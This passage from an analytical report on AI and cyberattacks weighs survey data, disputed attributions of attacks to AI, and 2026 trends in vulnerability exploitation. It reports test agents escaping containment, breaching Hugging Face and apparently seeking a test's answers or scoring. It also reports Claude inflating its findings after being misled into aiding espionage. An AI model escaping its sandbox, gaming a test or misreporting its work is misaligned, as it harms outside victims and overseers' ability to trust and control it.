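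The most detailed survey of professionals is in *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. It covered 111 national security practitioners, 42 of whom answered the optional cybersecurity questions. The paper also cites a survey of security leaders by Darktrace, a company that sells AI security products.

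| People surveyed | Dates | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Gallup) | Published October 2025 | Will foreign governments use AI to attack the US within 20 years? | Nearly 90% at least somewhat likely, 43% very likely |
| US adults (Pew) | 17–23 February 2026 | How will increased use of AI affect the security of your personal information? | 71% less secure, 3% more secure |
| 750 Republican voters (ARI) | 8–10 May 2026 | How concerned are you that hostile governments, criminals or terrorists could exploit advanced AI to cause serious harm to Americans? | 43% very, 40% somewhat |
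| US adults (ABC, Post and Ipsos) | October 2026 | How great is the risk of AI hacking secure computer systems? | 73% high |
| Over 1,500 security leaders (Darktrace) | February 2026 | Does AI improve defenders' speed? | 96% agree |
| 42 practitioners, mostly cybersecurity experts (Institute for Security and Technology) | 30 April–15 July 2026 | How great is the risk from AI-assisted discovery and use of flaws? | 52% critical, 90% critical or high |

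The table paraphrases the questions, and their wording differs too much to show which group is more worried. The October poll question was about hacking by AI itself, while the practitioners rated a tool that people might use. That difference probably matters, because Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI threatening humans.

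The public and practitioners differed most clearly on defence. Only 3 per cent of Pew's respondents expected AI to make their information more secure, whereas 88 per cent of the 42 practitioners expected it to bring significant or transformational gains in cyber defence. However, 57 per cent of the practitioners also thought AI would favour attackers in the near term. Pew's respondents may have been thinking mainly of companies collecting their data, which better defences against hackers would not prevent.

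The practitioners' answers should be read with caution. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited respondents through professional networks, and most had worked for the US government. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, supported the survey. Even with a random sample of 42 people, the 52 per cent figure would have had a margin of error of about 15 percentage points.

None of these surveys isolates the effect of Mythos. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. It surveyed largely the same Americans before the announcement, in February and March, and again in June and July. The share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42 to 39 per cent, a change within the margin of error. The share who had heard at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78 to 76 per cent. The survey could detect changes in opinion,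 since it recorded a 12-point rise in opposition to local data centres over the same period. But neither round included a question about hacking, so the survey would have missed any increase in worry about attacks that didn't change people's general view of AI.

### The certainty trough

In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), the sociologist Donald MacKenzie studied how much different people trusted the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The engineers who produced the accuracy figures knew how uncertain the figures were. Managers and officers who relied on the figures but had not produced them were the most confident. People outside the programme who distrusted it or favoured a rival weapon were the most doubtful. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the confident middle group forms a dip, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

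Some reactions to Mythos fit this pattern. Anthropic's researchers reported failed exploits and missing protections. 80,000 Hours, which already took AI risks seriously but had not tested the model, made a much stronger claim. Newport and LeCun, who distrusted the company's account, doubted it most. The cybersecurity practitioners may also belong in the confident middle, since 92 per cent of them said existing AI agents could find software flaws faster than experts.

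Other reactions don't fit MacKenzie's theory. Friedman was no closer to the work than Newport, yet he accepted Anthropic's claims and added to them. Lindner and Lewis had similar jobs but disagreed. AISI did not build Mythos, but it described the limits of its tests carefully. The theory can explain this caution by grouping AISI with the engineers, because the institute produced its own evidence. But the theory can fit almost any set of opinions if an observer decides which group people belong to only after hearing what they think.

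Published opinions are also a biased sample, because editors and audiences tend to prefer firm views. A better test would ask Anthropic's engineers, AISI's testers, bank security chiefs and the public the same question, and how sure they are of their answers. The question could be how likely Mythos Preview is to take over a fully updated Windows computer remotely without human help. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, the bank security chiefs who rely on other people's tests should be the most confident that Mythos Preview can do it.

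## Attacks attributed to AI

The arguments about Mythos mostly concerned what a model might do. A real attack leaves evidence, but it rarely shows that AI was involved. A victim may find that passwords were stolen and files altered, and may have a record of the commands used, but all of this can look the same whether a person or a model carried out the attack. Investigators therefore have to infer whether AI was involved, and anyone who already expects AI to run attacks will accept that conclusion on less evidence.

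Saying that AI attacked someone implies that a person used a model, that the model did much of the work, that the attack reached a real victim, and that particular people were responsible. Since 2025, reports of AI attacks have often been right about some of these points and wrong or vague about others.

### Two errors of 2025

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues claimed in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* that AI drove 80 per cent of ransomware attacks, in which criminals encrypt a victim's files and demand payment. Two of the four authors worked at MIT's Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells an AI-driven product for measuring cyber risk. They attributed 2,272 of the 2,811 attacks they counted, or 80.83 per cent, to groups that used AI.

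If they believed that a group used AI, they included all its attacks in the total, whether or not AI had played any part in them. This added 815 attacks by LockBit, one of the largest groups.

The sample was also much narrower than the headline implied. According to the paper's tables, ten groups carried out exactly 2,811 attacks in 2024, and eight of them carried out 2,272. The other two, Play and Medusa, carried out the remaining 19 per cent. The result therefore can't be a share of all ransomware attacks, because the total leaves out every other group.

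The evidence that the eight groups used AI was poor. For four of them, Siegel and colleagues cited advisories from the US agency CISA, none of which mentions AI, as Gooding (2025) pointed out. For a fifth, Akira, they cited a web page with the phrase "poised to unleash AI-driven attacks in 2025" in its title, so they used a forecast about 2025 as evidence about 2024. The source for FunkSec, a report by the security company Check Point, does describe the group as AI-powered in its title, but FunkSec accounted for only 74 of the attacks.

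The figure circulated for months before anyone prominent challenged it. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that it came from "comprehensive, real-world data". At the end of October, Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher who monitors many of the groups, called the paper behind the figure "absolutely ridiculous". He objected that it described Emotet, malware that had disappeared years earlier, as AI-driven. The paper also claimed that the REvil group used AI to set its ransom demands, although none of the cited sources said so.

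MIT Sloan then took the paper down and posted a note saying it was "being updated based on some recent reviews", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Siegel replied that the paper's main points were that criminals were using more AI and that "we should find a way to measure it". If nobody had yet found a way to measure it, the paper had no basis for its figure of 80.83 per cent.

Beaumont also said that he had never seen an AI ransomware incident, and dozens of other professionals replied that they hadn't either. This is good evidence that AI-run attacks were not the norm in 2025, but weaker evidence about smaller uses of AI, because investigators may not be able to tell a deceptive email written by a chatbot from any other. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, found that criminals were using AI to write deceptive emails and imitate voices. According to Gooding, the only malware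 relying on AI that the agency knew of was in researchers' demonstrations.

One of those demonstrations had already caused a false alarm. On 27 August 2025, the security company ESET (2025) announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware. ESET had found the files on VirusTotal, a Google site where people upload suspicious programs for scanning. The program contained written instructions for a language model, which would generate the attack code on the victim's machine.

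ESET was therefore right that PromptLock used AI. It also said from the start that it had not seen the program in an actual attack, and that PromptLock was probably a proof of concept or unfinished. But on the day of the announcement, *First Known AI-Powered Ransomware Found By Security Researchers* (Witts, 2025) reported that ESET had found PromptLock "in the wild", meaning in real use.

Researchers at New York University recognised PromptLock as their own. They had built it for a study and uploaded it to VirusTotal during routine testing without marking it as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*. It did not work outside the laboratory. The researchers contacted ESET, which on 3 September added a correction to its announcement but still called the software the first known AI-powered ransomware. That description is fair, but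 nobody had used PromptLock to extort money.

Md Raz, who led the study, said the confusion showed that such systems were sophisticated enough to deceive security experts. That overstates the program's sophistication, because ESET had correctly worked out what it did, and nothing in the files identified who wrote them. ESET's warning about the direction of malware proved more accurate than the headlines, since Google later reported malware that used language models in real operations, according to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*.

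### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

On 13 November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used Claude Code, an Anthropic product, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies (*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, 2025). Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions and said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

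The attackers chose the targets and built software that divided each attack into small technical tasks. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Copies of Claude then explored networks, found and exploited flaws, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data. People approved the move from exploring to attacking, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

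Anthropic did not explain what the percentage measures. In one of its two examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People therefore accounted for about 3 to 5 per cent of the working time in these examples, but their share of the decisions would be much larger, because they decided whom to attack and whether to continue. Anthropic could also see only what the group did with Claude. It found signs that the attackers had handed their access to other teams, whose work it could not observe.

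Claude often exaggerated what it had achieved. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anyone reading Anthropic's logs has to do the same, because a log is reliable evidence that Claude claimed to have broken into a system, but not that it succeeded.

Anthropic's summary initially gave the speed of the attack as thousands of requests per second. The next day, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second", so the first figure was probably at least a hundred times too high. The full report treats the speed as proof that the model was working autonomously. Fast requests suggest that software was sending them, but ordinary scanning tools are also fast, and the attackers used many of those. Anthropic could tell that Claude was involved without relying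 on speed because it could read the requests, but its readers had no access to them.

Beaumont, who had helped to expose the ransomware paper, complained to CyberScoop that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces such as the addresses of the attackers' computers. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that other organisations can use these traces to check whether the same attackers have reached their networks. One consultant summed up Anthropic's report as "90% Flex 10% Value", according to The Stack. Another critic, Daniel Card, called it "a marketing stunt" in heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*.

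Anthropic said in its report that it had notified the authorities and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. Its threat-intelligence chief, Jacob Klein, told CyberScoop that it had shared indicators privately. Private sharing may have helped the victims, but it did not allow the public to check Anthropic's account. Digitpatrox reported that the news site BleepingComputer had asked for technical details and received no reply.

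The complaint that no indicators of compromise were published was justified. Indicators such as network addresses and malicious files could have shown that the intrusions took place and helped to identify the attackers, but not how much of the work a model did. To check the claim that AI did 80 to 90 per cent of it, an outsider would have needed to read at least a sample of the logs.

Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, doubted that the attackers could have got models to do what nobody else could. Anthropic's account can be true without that, because the attackers used mostly standard open-source tools, people stepped in at the main decisions, and few of the intrusions demonstrably worked. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, models from that autumn made progress through a simulated company network but never took it over completely. Those results fit well with a campaign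 in which a model did a lot of routine work for skilled operators.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story, since it recommended AI for defence in the same report. Semafor cited research suggesting that companies can gain trust by disclosing bad news about themselves, but that vague or repeated disclosures can provoke scepticism. However, Anthropic included unflattering details that a company writing pure advertising would probably have left out: the attackers had deceived Claude with a simple cover story, and Claude had then invented results.

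### A criminal exploit and a ransomware operation

Anthropic could examine its own model's records, but investigators often have only what the attackers leave behind. In May 2026, Google's threat-intelligence group reported that criminals had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the second check after a password, in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), the criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their own errors probably disrupted the plan. Google reported the flaw to the tool's developers, who fixed it.

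Google concluded from the code, with high confidence, that a model wrote the script. Notebookcheck reported that the script contained many explanatory comments of the kind found in teaching material, and a severity score that the model had apparently made up. Google's confidence seems reasonable, because a criminal has little reason to add such comments to an attack script and even less to invent a severity score.

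It is harder to tell from such traits whether AI also found the flaw, because a person could have found it and then asked a chatbot to write the script, which would contain the same comments. HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* nevertheless treated the case as proof that AI is excellent at spotting this type of flaw. The phrase "used by threat actors" in the headline is also an overstatement, since Google thought it might have stopped the campaign before it began.

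Google did not name the affected tool, so outsiders could not easily examine the flaw. Expert Insights' *Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (2026) reports that Google did not think the criminals had used its own model, Gemini, but could not say which model they had used. Heelan's experiment in January had already shown that models could write exploits for new flaws. This makes Google's conclusion more plausible, but it is not evidence of who wrote this script.

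In mid-2026, the security company Sysdig reported what it assessed to be the first ransomware operation that a language model had run from beginning to end. Sysdig named the attacker JadePuffer, which, unlike PromptLock, had a real victim. The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It then collected passwords, moved to a database the victim used for its business, and encrypted it for extortion.

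Much of the evidence that AI was involved comes from how the attacker behaved. It worked on several tasks at once, and when one approach failed it tried another. PolySwarm, summarising Sysdig's findings, noted that the attacker rewrote its own attack code after failed attempts. A simple script would have stopped or repeated the same step, but a skilled person could have adapted the same way, though probably more slowly. An attacker can also combine scripts with occasional human decisions.

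Accounts of the human role differ. WatchGuard's *Ransomware* describes the agent as working "without human intervention", but ITPro noted that the operation still needed a human in the loop. Both could be true if a person set up the operation and the agent carried out the individual steps. WatchGuard also says that most of what is known about JadePuffer comes from Sysdig's research, so the many articles about it are not independent confirmation.

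JadePuffer is weak evidence of skill at finding flaws or developing new exploits, because it used flaws that were already public, one of them catalogued in 2021. If Sysdig is right, the advance was in connecting the steps on a live network, which the 2024 experiments with GPT-4 had not tested. A single successful operation also doesn't show how many others failed.

### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

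On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to the police but did not know which model was responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported that the attacker had taken tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 of them.

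Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said the agents were its own. It had been testing their hacking ability with reduced safeguards, on tasks that included the ExploitGym benchmark. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had acted without malice, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

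The incident is the best public evidence so far that AI agents can carry out a real intrusion without human direction. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability in real software, left the environment meant to contain them, and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. They had to find a vulnerability, develop an exploit and break in, which most tests measure separately. Hugging Face was also a working company with staff who could respond, whereas the UK institute's tests used simulated networks.

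Those staff caught and contained the attack, so it doesn't show that the agents could stay hidden from a competent security team. The agents also had resources that few criminals could match. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent working alone might not have got nearly as far. The main model was also unavailable to the public, and OpenAI described it as an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

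The companies' accounts of the incident changed as they learned more. OpenAI first said it involved a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. It later said that the research model was the main cause and that Astra was not involved. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that dated corrections like these are a strength, because readers can see what changed and why. The corrections also matter for judging the models' abilities, since anyone who relied on the early reports might have credited the intrusion to Astra.

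Explanations of why the agents attacked also changed. Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for answers to help them pass the test. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write the company's account, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The motive doesn't change what the agents were able to do, but the differing explanations show how easily an investigator could misread such an attack. A criminal group would have been a natural suspect before OpenAI came forward.

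Hugging Face inferred from the attacker's behaviour that it was an AI agent, and OpenAI's records later confirmed this. That gives some support to the similar reasoning in the JadePuffer case, although one correct inference doesn't establish how reliable the method is.

### Ranking and checking the evidence

The table ranks the cases by the strength of the public evidence that AI was involved at all.

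| Rank | Case | Main evidence for AI | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hugging Face intrusion | Logs from the model's provider, the victim's records and outside reviews | How well the agents would do against other targets |
| 2 | PromptLock | Instructions to a model inside the program, later confirmed by its makers | None about AI, but there was no attack |
| 3 | GTG-1002 | Provider's logs, which the public has not seen | How much of the work Claude did |
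| 4 | AI-written exploit | Traits of the code | Whether AI also found the flaw |
| 5 | JadePuffer | Inference from speed and behaviour | How much a person did |
| 6 | 80 per cent ransomware paper | Assertion about whole groups | Whether AI played a part in any given attack |

It is debatable whether the AI-written exploit or JadePuffer is stronger evidence of an AI attack. The exploit's invented severity score is hard to explain without a language model, whereas a skilled person could have produced much of JadePuffer's behaviour. But JadePuffer is better evidence of how independently the AI worked, because comments in a script can't show who was directing the attack.

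Expectations matter most when the evidence is weak. Suppose that a certain clue is 20 times as common in attacks run by AI as in other attacks. Bayes' rule gives the odds that AI ran an attack containing the clue:

odds after seeing the clue = odds before × 20

Two people can reason correctly from a clue that is 20 times as common in AI-run attacks as in others and still reach different conclusions. Someone who believes that AI runs 80 per cent of attacks starts with odds of 4 to 1, which the clue raises to 80 to 1, a probability of about 99 per cent. Someone who thinks AI runs 1 per cent of attacks starts with odds of 1 to 99 and ends at 20 to 99, or about 17 per cent. If the clue were 10,000 times as common in AI-run attacks, both would end up at 99 per cent or higher. A provider's logs can be that convincing, but teaching-style comments and quick changes of approach probably can't.

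Nobody has published a good estimate of how much more common such clues are in AI-run attacks than in human ones. Researchers could measure this by having people and models attack the same simulated networks, then giving investigators the records without saying who was responsible. The test should include attacks by a person and a model working together, since these are probably the hardest to classify. Researchers would also need to repeat the test, because ordinary programmers and criminals increasingly use AI to write code, so a comment in a model's style no longer distinguishes an AI-run attack from a human one with some AI help.

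The most useful check on a real incident is to compare the victim's records with those of the companies that run the models. If the times and actions match, as they did for Hugging Face, there is little doubt that AI took part. An outside reviewer could read private logs and confirm the main claims without publishing anything that would help attackers. Anthropic could have asked one to check its estimate for GTG-1002.

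However, investigators can't tell from providers' records how common AI attacks are. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, but these are selected cases from one provider. Attackers can also avoid leaving such records by running an open-weight model on their own computers. PromptLock was designed to use a model this way. As open-weight models improve, investigators will probably have to rely more on code and behaviour, the kinds of evidence that people can most easily interpret to fit their hopes or fears.

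## The predicted wave of exploitation and the 2026 data

An incident such as the Hugging Face intrusion can show that AI agents can break into a live network, but not whether attacks are becoming more common. Many people expected attacks to increase. If models make it easy to find flaws and write exploits, attackers will have far more of both, and may use them before anyone installs the patches. Some people called the expected result a "vulnpocalypse", a wave of newly discovered flaws that attackers exploit on a mass scale, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026).

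The number of published flaws more than doubled in 2026. The number that attackers are known to have used grew only slightly in the first half of the year, then much faster from July.

### Why people expected a surge

In *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025), Guo, Potter and colleagues argued that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term. They used research papers and incident reports to grade AI's effect on each stage of attack and defence, from no demonstrated effect to large-scale use. Criminals were already using AI widely to deceive people, but most AI attacks on software had happened only in research. AI was helping defenders detect threats, but few organisations used it to check and repair flaws. The researchers thought repair would probably become the bottleneck if flaws became easy to find.

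Guo and colleagues thought a coordinated effort could later give defenders the advantage, and recommended giving defenders early access to new models. Anthropic did this in 2026 with Project Glasswing.

The National Academies panel, which also expected attackers to benefit first, was more hopeful about the longer term. AI could let an organisation look for flaws, patch them and watch for intruders continuously instead of at intervals. That should favour defenders, because attackers can't easily see as much of a system as its defenders can. The panel thought restricting access to the best models might give organisations some time to make this change, but not much, because capable open models would spread.

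These forecasts give a direction but no number of attacks or date, so they are hard to score. Two others are easier to check. In October 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), an expert review, stated that the time available to fix a flaw after its disclosure was only days in some cases, and predicted that it would shrink further.

Timothée Chauvin made the bolder forecast in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*. Chauvin, who co-wrote Epoch AI's review of Mythos Preview, noted that CISA added about 240 flaws to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, while about 4,000 flaws had a critical rating. He thought attackers ignored most of the 4,000 mainly because they lacked time. He expected them to exploit every flaw they could once AI could write the exploits. Taken literally, that would mean about 17 times as many exploited flaws, though he gave no date.

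One objection to the predicted wave was always that an attack usually takes several steps, and making exploits easier to develop helps with only one of them. Defenders have to fix every flaw while an attacker needs only one, but they may notice the attack at any step.

### More published flaws than forecast

FIRST, an international association of security teams, forecasts the number of new CVEs each year. In February 2026, its median forecast for the year was 59,427, with a 90 per cent interval from 30,012 to 117,673, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). In June, FIRST raised its estimate to about 66,000, according to the *Cybersecurity Monthly Report (June 2026)* (2026) from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs.

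Both figures were much too low. By November the count had passed 100,000, more than twice the total for 2025, according to VulnCheck's figures in Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026). That is at least 68 per cent above the February median and 52 per cent above the June estimate. The count so far is within FIRST's February interval, but that interval ranged from a large fall to more than a doubling.

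The February forecast was fairly accurate through April. In *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, Gamblin (2026) counted 20,293 CVEs in the first four months, a pace of about 61,000 a year. He wrote that this was 46 per cent above FIRST's forecast, but he used a baseline of 43,757 CVEs for the year, far below FIRST's published median.

Much of the growth up to then came from record-keeping. GitHub was giving CVE numbers to flaws already listed in its own database, and its entries rose from 785 in the first four months of 2025 to 4,313 in the same months of 2026. Entries from VulnCheck, a data vendor that also issues CVE numbers, rose from 26 to 837. Gamblin put AI's share of all new CVEs below 1 per cent and concluded that there was no explosion of vulnerabilities. This backfilling also makes exploitation look rarer, because it adds entries that attackers mostly ignore. Gamblin expected fewer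 than 1 per cent of GitHub's and VulnCheck's new entries to need urgent attention.

His conclusion was reasonable in May but soon out of date. Gamblin's updated model projected 5,499 CVEs for August, and the actual number was nearly twice that. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) shows the monthly count rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). The count therefore grew 113 per cent in seven months, or about 11 per cent a month, doubling every six and a half months. This rate is approximate, since Gamblin counted only 4,283 CVEs in January.

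Backfilling probably explains much less of the summer's growth, because Microsoft and Google were finding flaws in widely used products. Microsoft fixed 206 flaws in its June update, a record at the time, and 622 in July, as CyberScoop reported. In November it fixed more than 1,000. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws that the company listed in its Chrome browser in July, according to The Star's *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026). Josh Bressers, who coordinates disclosure at VulnCheck, told reporters that AI was undeniably behind most of the increase.

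### Exploitation in the first half of the year

VulnCheck keeps its own catalogue of exploited flaws, which is much larger than CISA's. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that VulnCheck added 495 flaws between January and June, 10 per cent more than in the previous six months. Over the same period, the number of new CVEs rose by 45 per cent. About 200 flaws showed signs of exploitation within 31 days of publication, almost exactly as many as in 2024 and 2025. CISA's catalogue had not grown faster by late July either. The security researcher Dustin Childs told The Star that the numbers did not support "the doom and gloom prophets".

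Garrity also looked at 1,061 flaws that people had found with the help of AI. Attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent, which he considered about the same as the general rate of 1.4 per cent.

But the two percentages measure different things. The 1.4 per cent is the number of flaws added to the catalogue, whatever their age, divided by the number of new CVEs. According to VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 flaws added had been public for more than a year before the first evidence of exploitation. That leaves 347, so attackers had exploited at most about 1 per cent of the roughly 35,000 CVEs published in those six months. Attackers may therefore exploit AI-found flaws slightly more often than other flaws of the same age. With only 14 cases, though, the difference could easily be chance, since the true rate for AI-found flaws could plausibly be anywhere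 between 0.8 and 2.2 per cent.

The comparison is also less clear because CVE records have no standard tag for flaws found with AI, and cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number. If AI also found many of the supposedly ordinary flaws, Garrity was partly comparing credited AI findings with uncredited ones.

Half of the flaws that Google's researchers identified as AI-found would let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others. The researchers thought this was largely because people use AI to check important software. They also described a case in which attackers exploited an AI-found flaw within four days of its disclosure, but called such cases an early indicator and not an established trend, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026).

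The Glasswing figures look the most reassuring. Of more than 23,000 candidate flaws that Claude had reported, Garrity traced 126 to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one. The 126 is the right number to compare with, because most of the 23,000 were still secret and attackers couldn't learn about them from announcements. One in 126 is 0.8 per cent, but such a small sample is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 4 per cent. If attackers found some of the undisclosed flaws themselves, nobody outside Anthropic and the affected projects could connect the attacks with Glasswing.

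Garrity concluded that people had overhyped AI's effect on exploitation, which so far was "real but modest". He also warned that evidence of exploitation often surfaces long after a flaw becomes public. In about 61 per cent of cases in his data, the first evidence came more than a month after publication.

### The rise since July

By November, VulnCheck had added 1,363 flaws to its catalogue in 2026, according to Clubic. VulnCheck (2026) reported 884 for all of 2025. Subtracting the 495 from the first half of 2026 leaves 868 since the beginning of July. Even if the count ran to the end of November, that is about 174 a month, roughly twice the rate of the first half.

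The rise is smaller in Google's data, which cover far fewer exploited flaws and end in August.

| Monthly average | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws added to the catalogue of VulnCheck, January–June | 74 | 83 | +12% |
| The same, July–November | 74 | at least 174 | at least +136% |
| Exploited flaws recorded by Google Threat Intelligence Group, January–August | 10.6 | 17.6 | +67% |
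| Zero-days among them | 8 | 11 | +38% |
| Exploited flaws that Google rated high-risk | 2.3 | 9.4 | about +300% |

Google recorded 141 exploited flaws in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The number it rated high-risk rose from 28 to 75, so serious flaws also make up a larger share of the total.

The number of zero-days exploited each year had been fairly stable before this. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. Attackers used about 88 in the first eight months of 2026, or 11 a month, so the year will very probably set a new record. Much of the increase came in August, when Google recorded 22. Without that month, the 2026 average would be about 9 a month, compared with 7.5 in 2025. The August figure may be chance or the start of a faster rise.

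Google suggested that most of the growth in exploitation came from n-days, possibly because attackers are using AI to develop exploits from patches and announcements. By its own averages, attackers exploited about seven more flaws a month than in 2025, of which about four were n-days and three were zero-days, so the majority was small. However, n-days started from a much lower number and more than doubled.

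The share of published flaws that VulnCheck lists as exploited has stayed at about 1.4 per cent, which Clubic calls stable. At a constant share, the number of exploited flaws doubles when the number of published flaws doubles. Garrity wrote in the summer that exploitation was not keeping up with disclosure, which was correct at the time, but VulnCheck's later figures suggest that it has kept up since.

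Some of the rise may only reflect better detection, a problem that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) raised about earlier increases in attacks. VulnCheck runs deliberately vulnerable computers to attract and record attackers, and 79 sources were each the first to report at least one exploited flaw in the first half of 2026. When more organisations watch for attacks, they record more exploited flaws even if attackers do nothing new. Late detection lowers the count, because investigators have yet to notice some of the attacks on recently published flaws. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

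All of these counts are also poor measures of a wave of attacks, because a flaw that one group uses against a single embassy counts the same as one that criminals use against 10,000 companies. AI could multiply the number of victims without raising these counts.

### The companies with early access

In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Thomas Mosk, an economist at Queen Mary University of London, tried to measure the effect of Mythos Preview. He compared 13 organisations that had early access through Project Glasswing with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's rules excluded. To exclude the effect of any worldwide change that affected both groups equally, he measured how much faster the first group's disclosures grew than the second group's after the launch.

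The Glasswing group's disclosures rose by about 120 per cent relative to the Chinese companies', or about 36 more flaws per organisation per month. High-impact flaws rose by about 150 per cent. The estimate depends heavily on the comparison. Against 26 large companies outside China, using data only up to May, the increase was about 40 per cent.

Attackers don't seem to have used the extra flaws. Both before and after the launch, the Glasswing organisations disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share of flaws that were exploited fell only because the total grew. Mosk warns that this fall is partly automatic, because many zero-days become public only after someone notices an attack, whereas a flaw found by scanning code usually hasn't been used in one.

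Researchers published more code for exploiting these organisations' flaws, roughly in proportion to the additional disclosures. Attackers therefore had more material but apparently left most of it unused. Mosk suggests that they have limited capacity and choose the flaws they expect to bring the best return. This fits Chauvin's belief that lack of time limits attackers. But if Chauvin is right, that limit will end when they can give the work to a capable model.

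Published exploit code can be a misleading sign of danger. VulnCheck found a 16.5 per cent rise in exploits for newly published flaws in 2025 and linked much of the rise to AI-generated code, some of which did not work.

Mosk's evidence on exploitation is better than a simple comparison of totals, but it reveals little about the rise since July. The result for the number of exploited flaws covers only those published no later than May, and it rules out a doubling of exploitation but not a moderate change. Attackers also had no public model as good as Mythos Preview at the time. Software makers fixed the flaws they disclosed as quickly as before the launch, but Mosk could not observe whether their customers installed the fixes.

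### Sparse and dense search

Chauvin's account of how flaws are discovered suggests that attackers could gain at first and lose later. Searching for flaws used to require so much skilled work that attackers and defenders each covered only a small part of any large program, which Chauvin calls sparse sampling. The two sides therefore seldom found the same flaws, and defenders' repairs rarely removed the ones attackers had found. AI makes it possible to search almost all of the code, which he calls dense sampling. If defenders find every flaw, attackers have no secret ones left.

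A simple calculation, which is not Chauvin's own, shows how the advantage could shift. Suppose that some software contains 1,000 flaws and that attackers and defenders each find a share *x* of them, searching independently. Attackers find 1,000*x* flaws, and defenders miss a share 1 − *x* of those. The number that only the attackers know is therefore

1,000*x*(1 − *x*)

If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, attackers know of 90 that defenders have missed. That number rises to 250 when each side finds half, then falls back to 90 when each finds 90 per cent. Better tools can therefore help attackers for a while even if defenders have the same tools.

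Chauvin expects attackers and defenders who use the same model on the same code to find many of the same flaws, so the two searches would be correlated, which helps defenders. If the correlation is *r*, the formula gains a factor of 1 − *r*, so a correlation of 0.6 would reduce the peak from 250 to 100. Attackers can lower the correlation by searching where defenders don't, as they already do with code that fuzzing hasn't reached.

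The formula also assumes that a flaw becomes harmless as soon as defenders find it. Chauvin predicts a rough 2026 and 2027 mainly because this isn't true of machines whose owners are slow to install patches. Many industrial and household devices rarely or never receive updates, and administrators hesitate to install updates because they can break a working system.

To add slow patching to the example, suppose that 20 per cent of machines lack any given patch and that attackers can write an exploit for every published flaw. An average machine then has 200*x* published flaws that attackers can use, as well as the secret ones.

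| Share that each side finds | Flaws only attackers know | Published flaws still unpatched on an average machine | Total attackers can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 20 | 110 |
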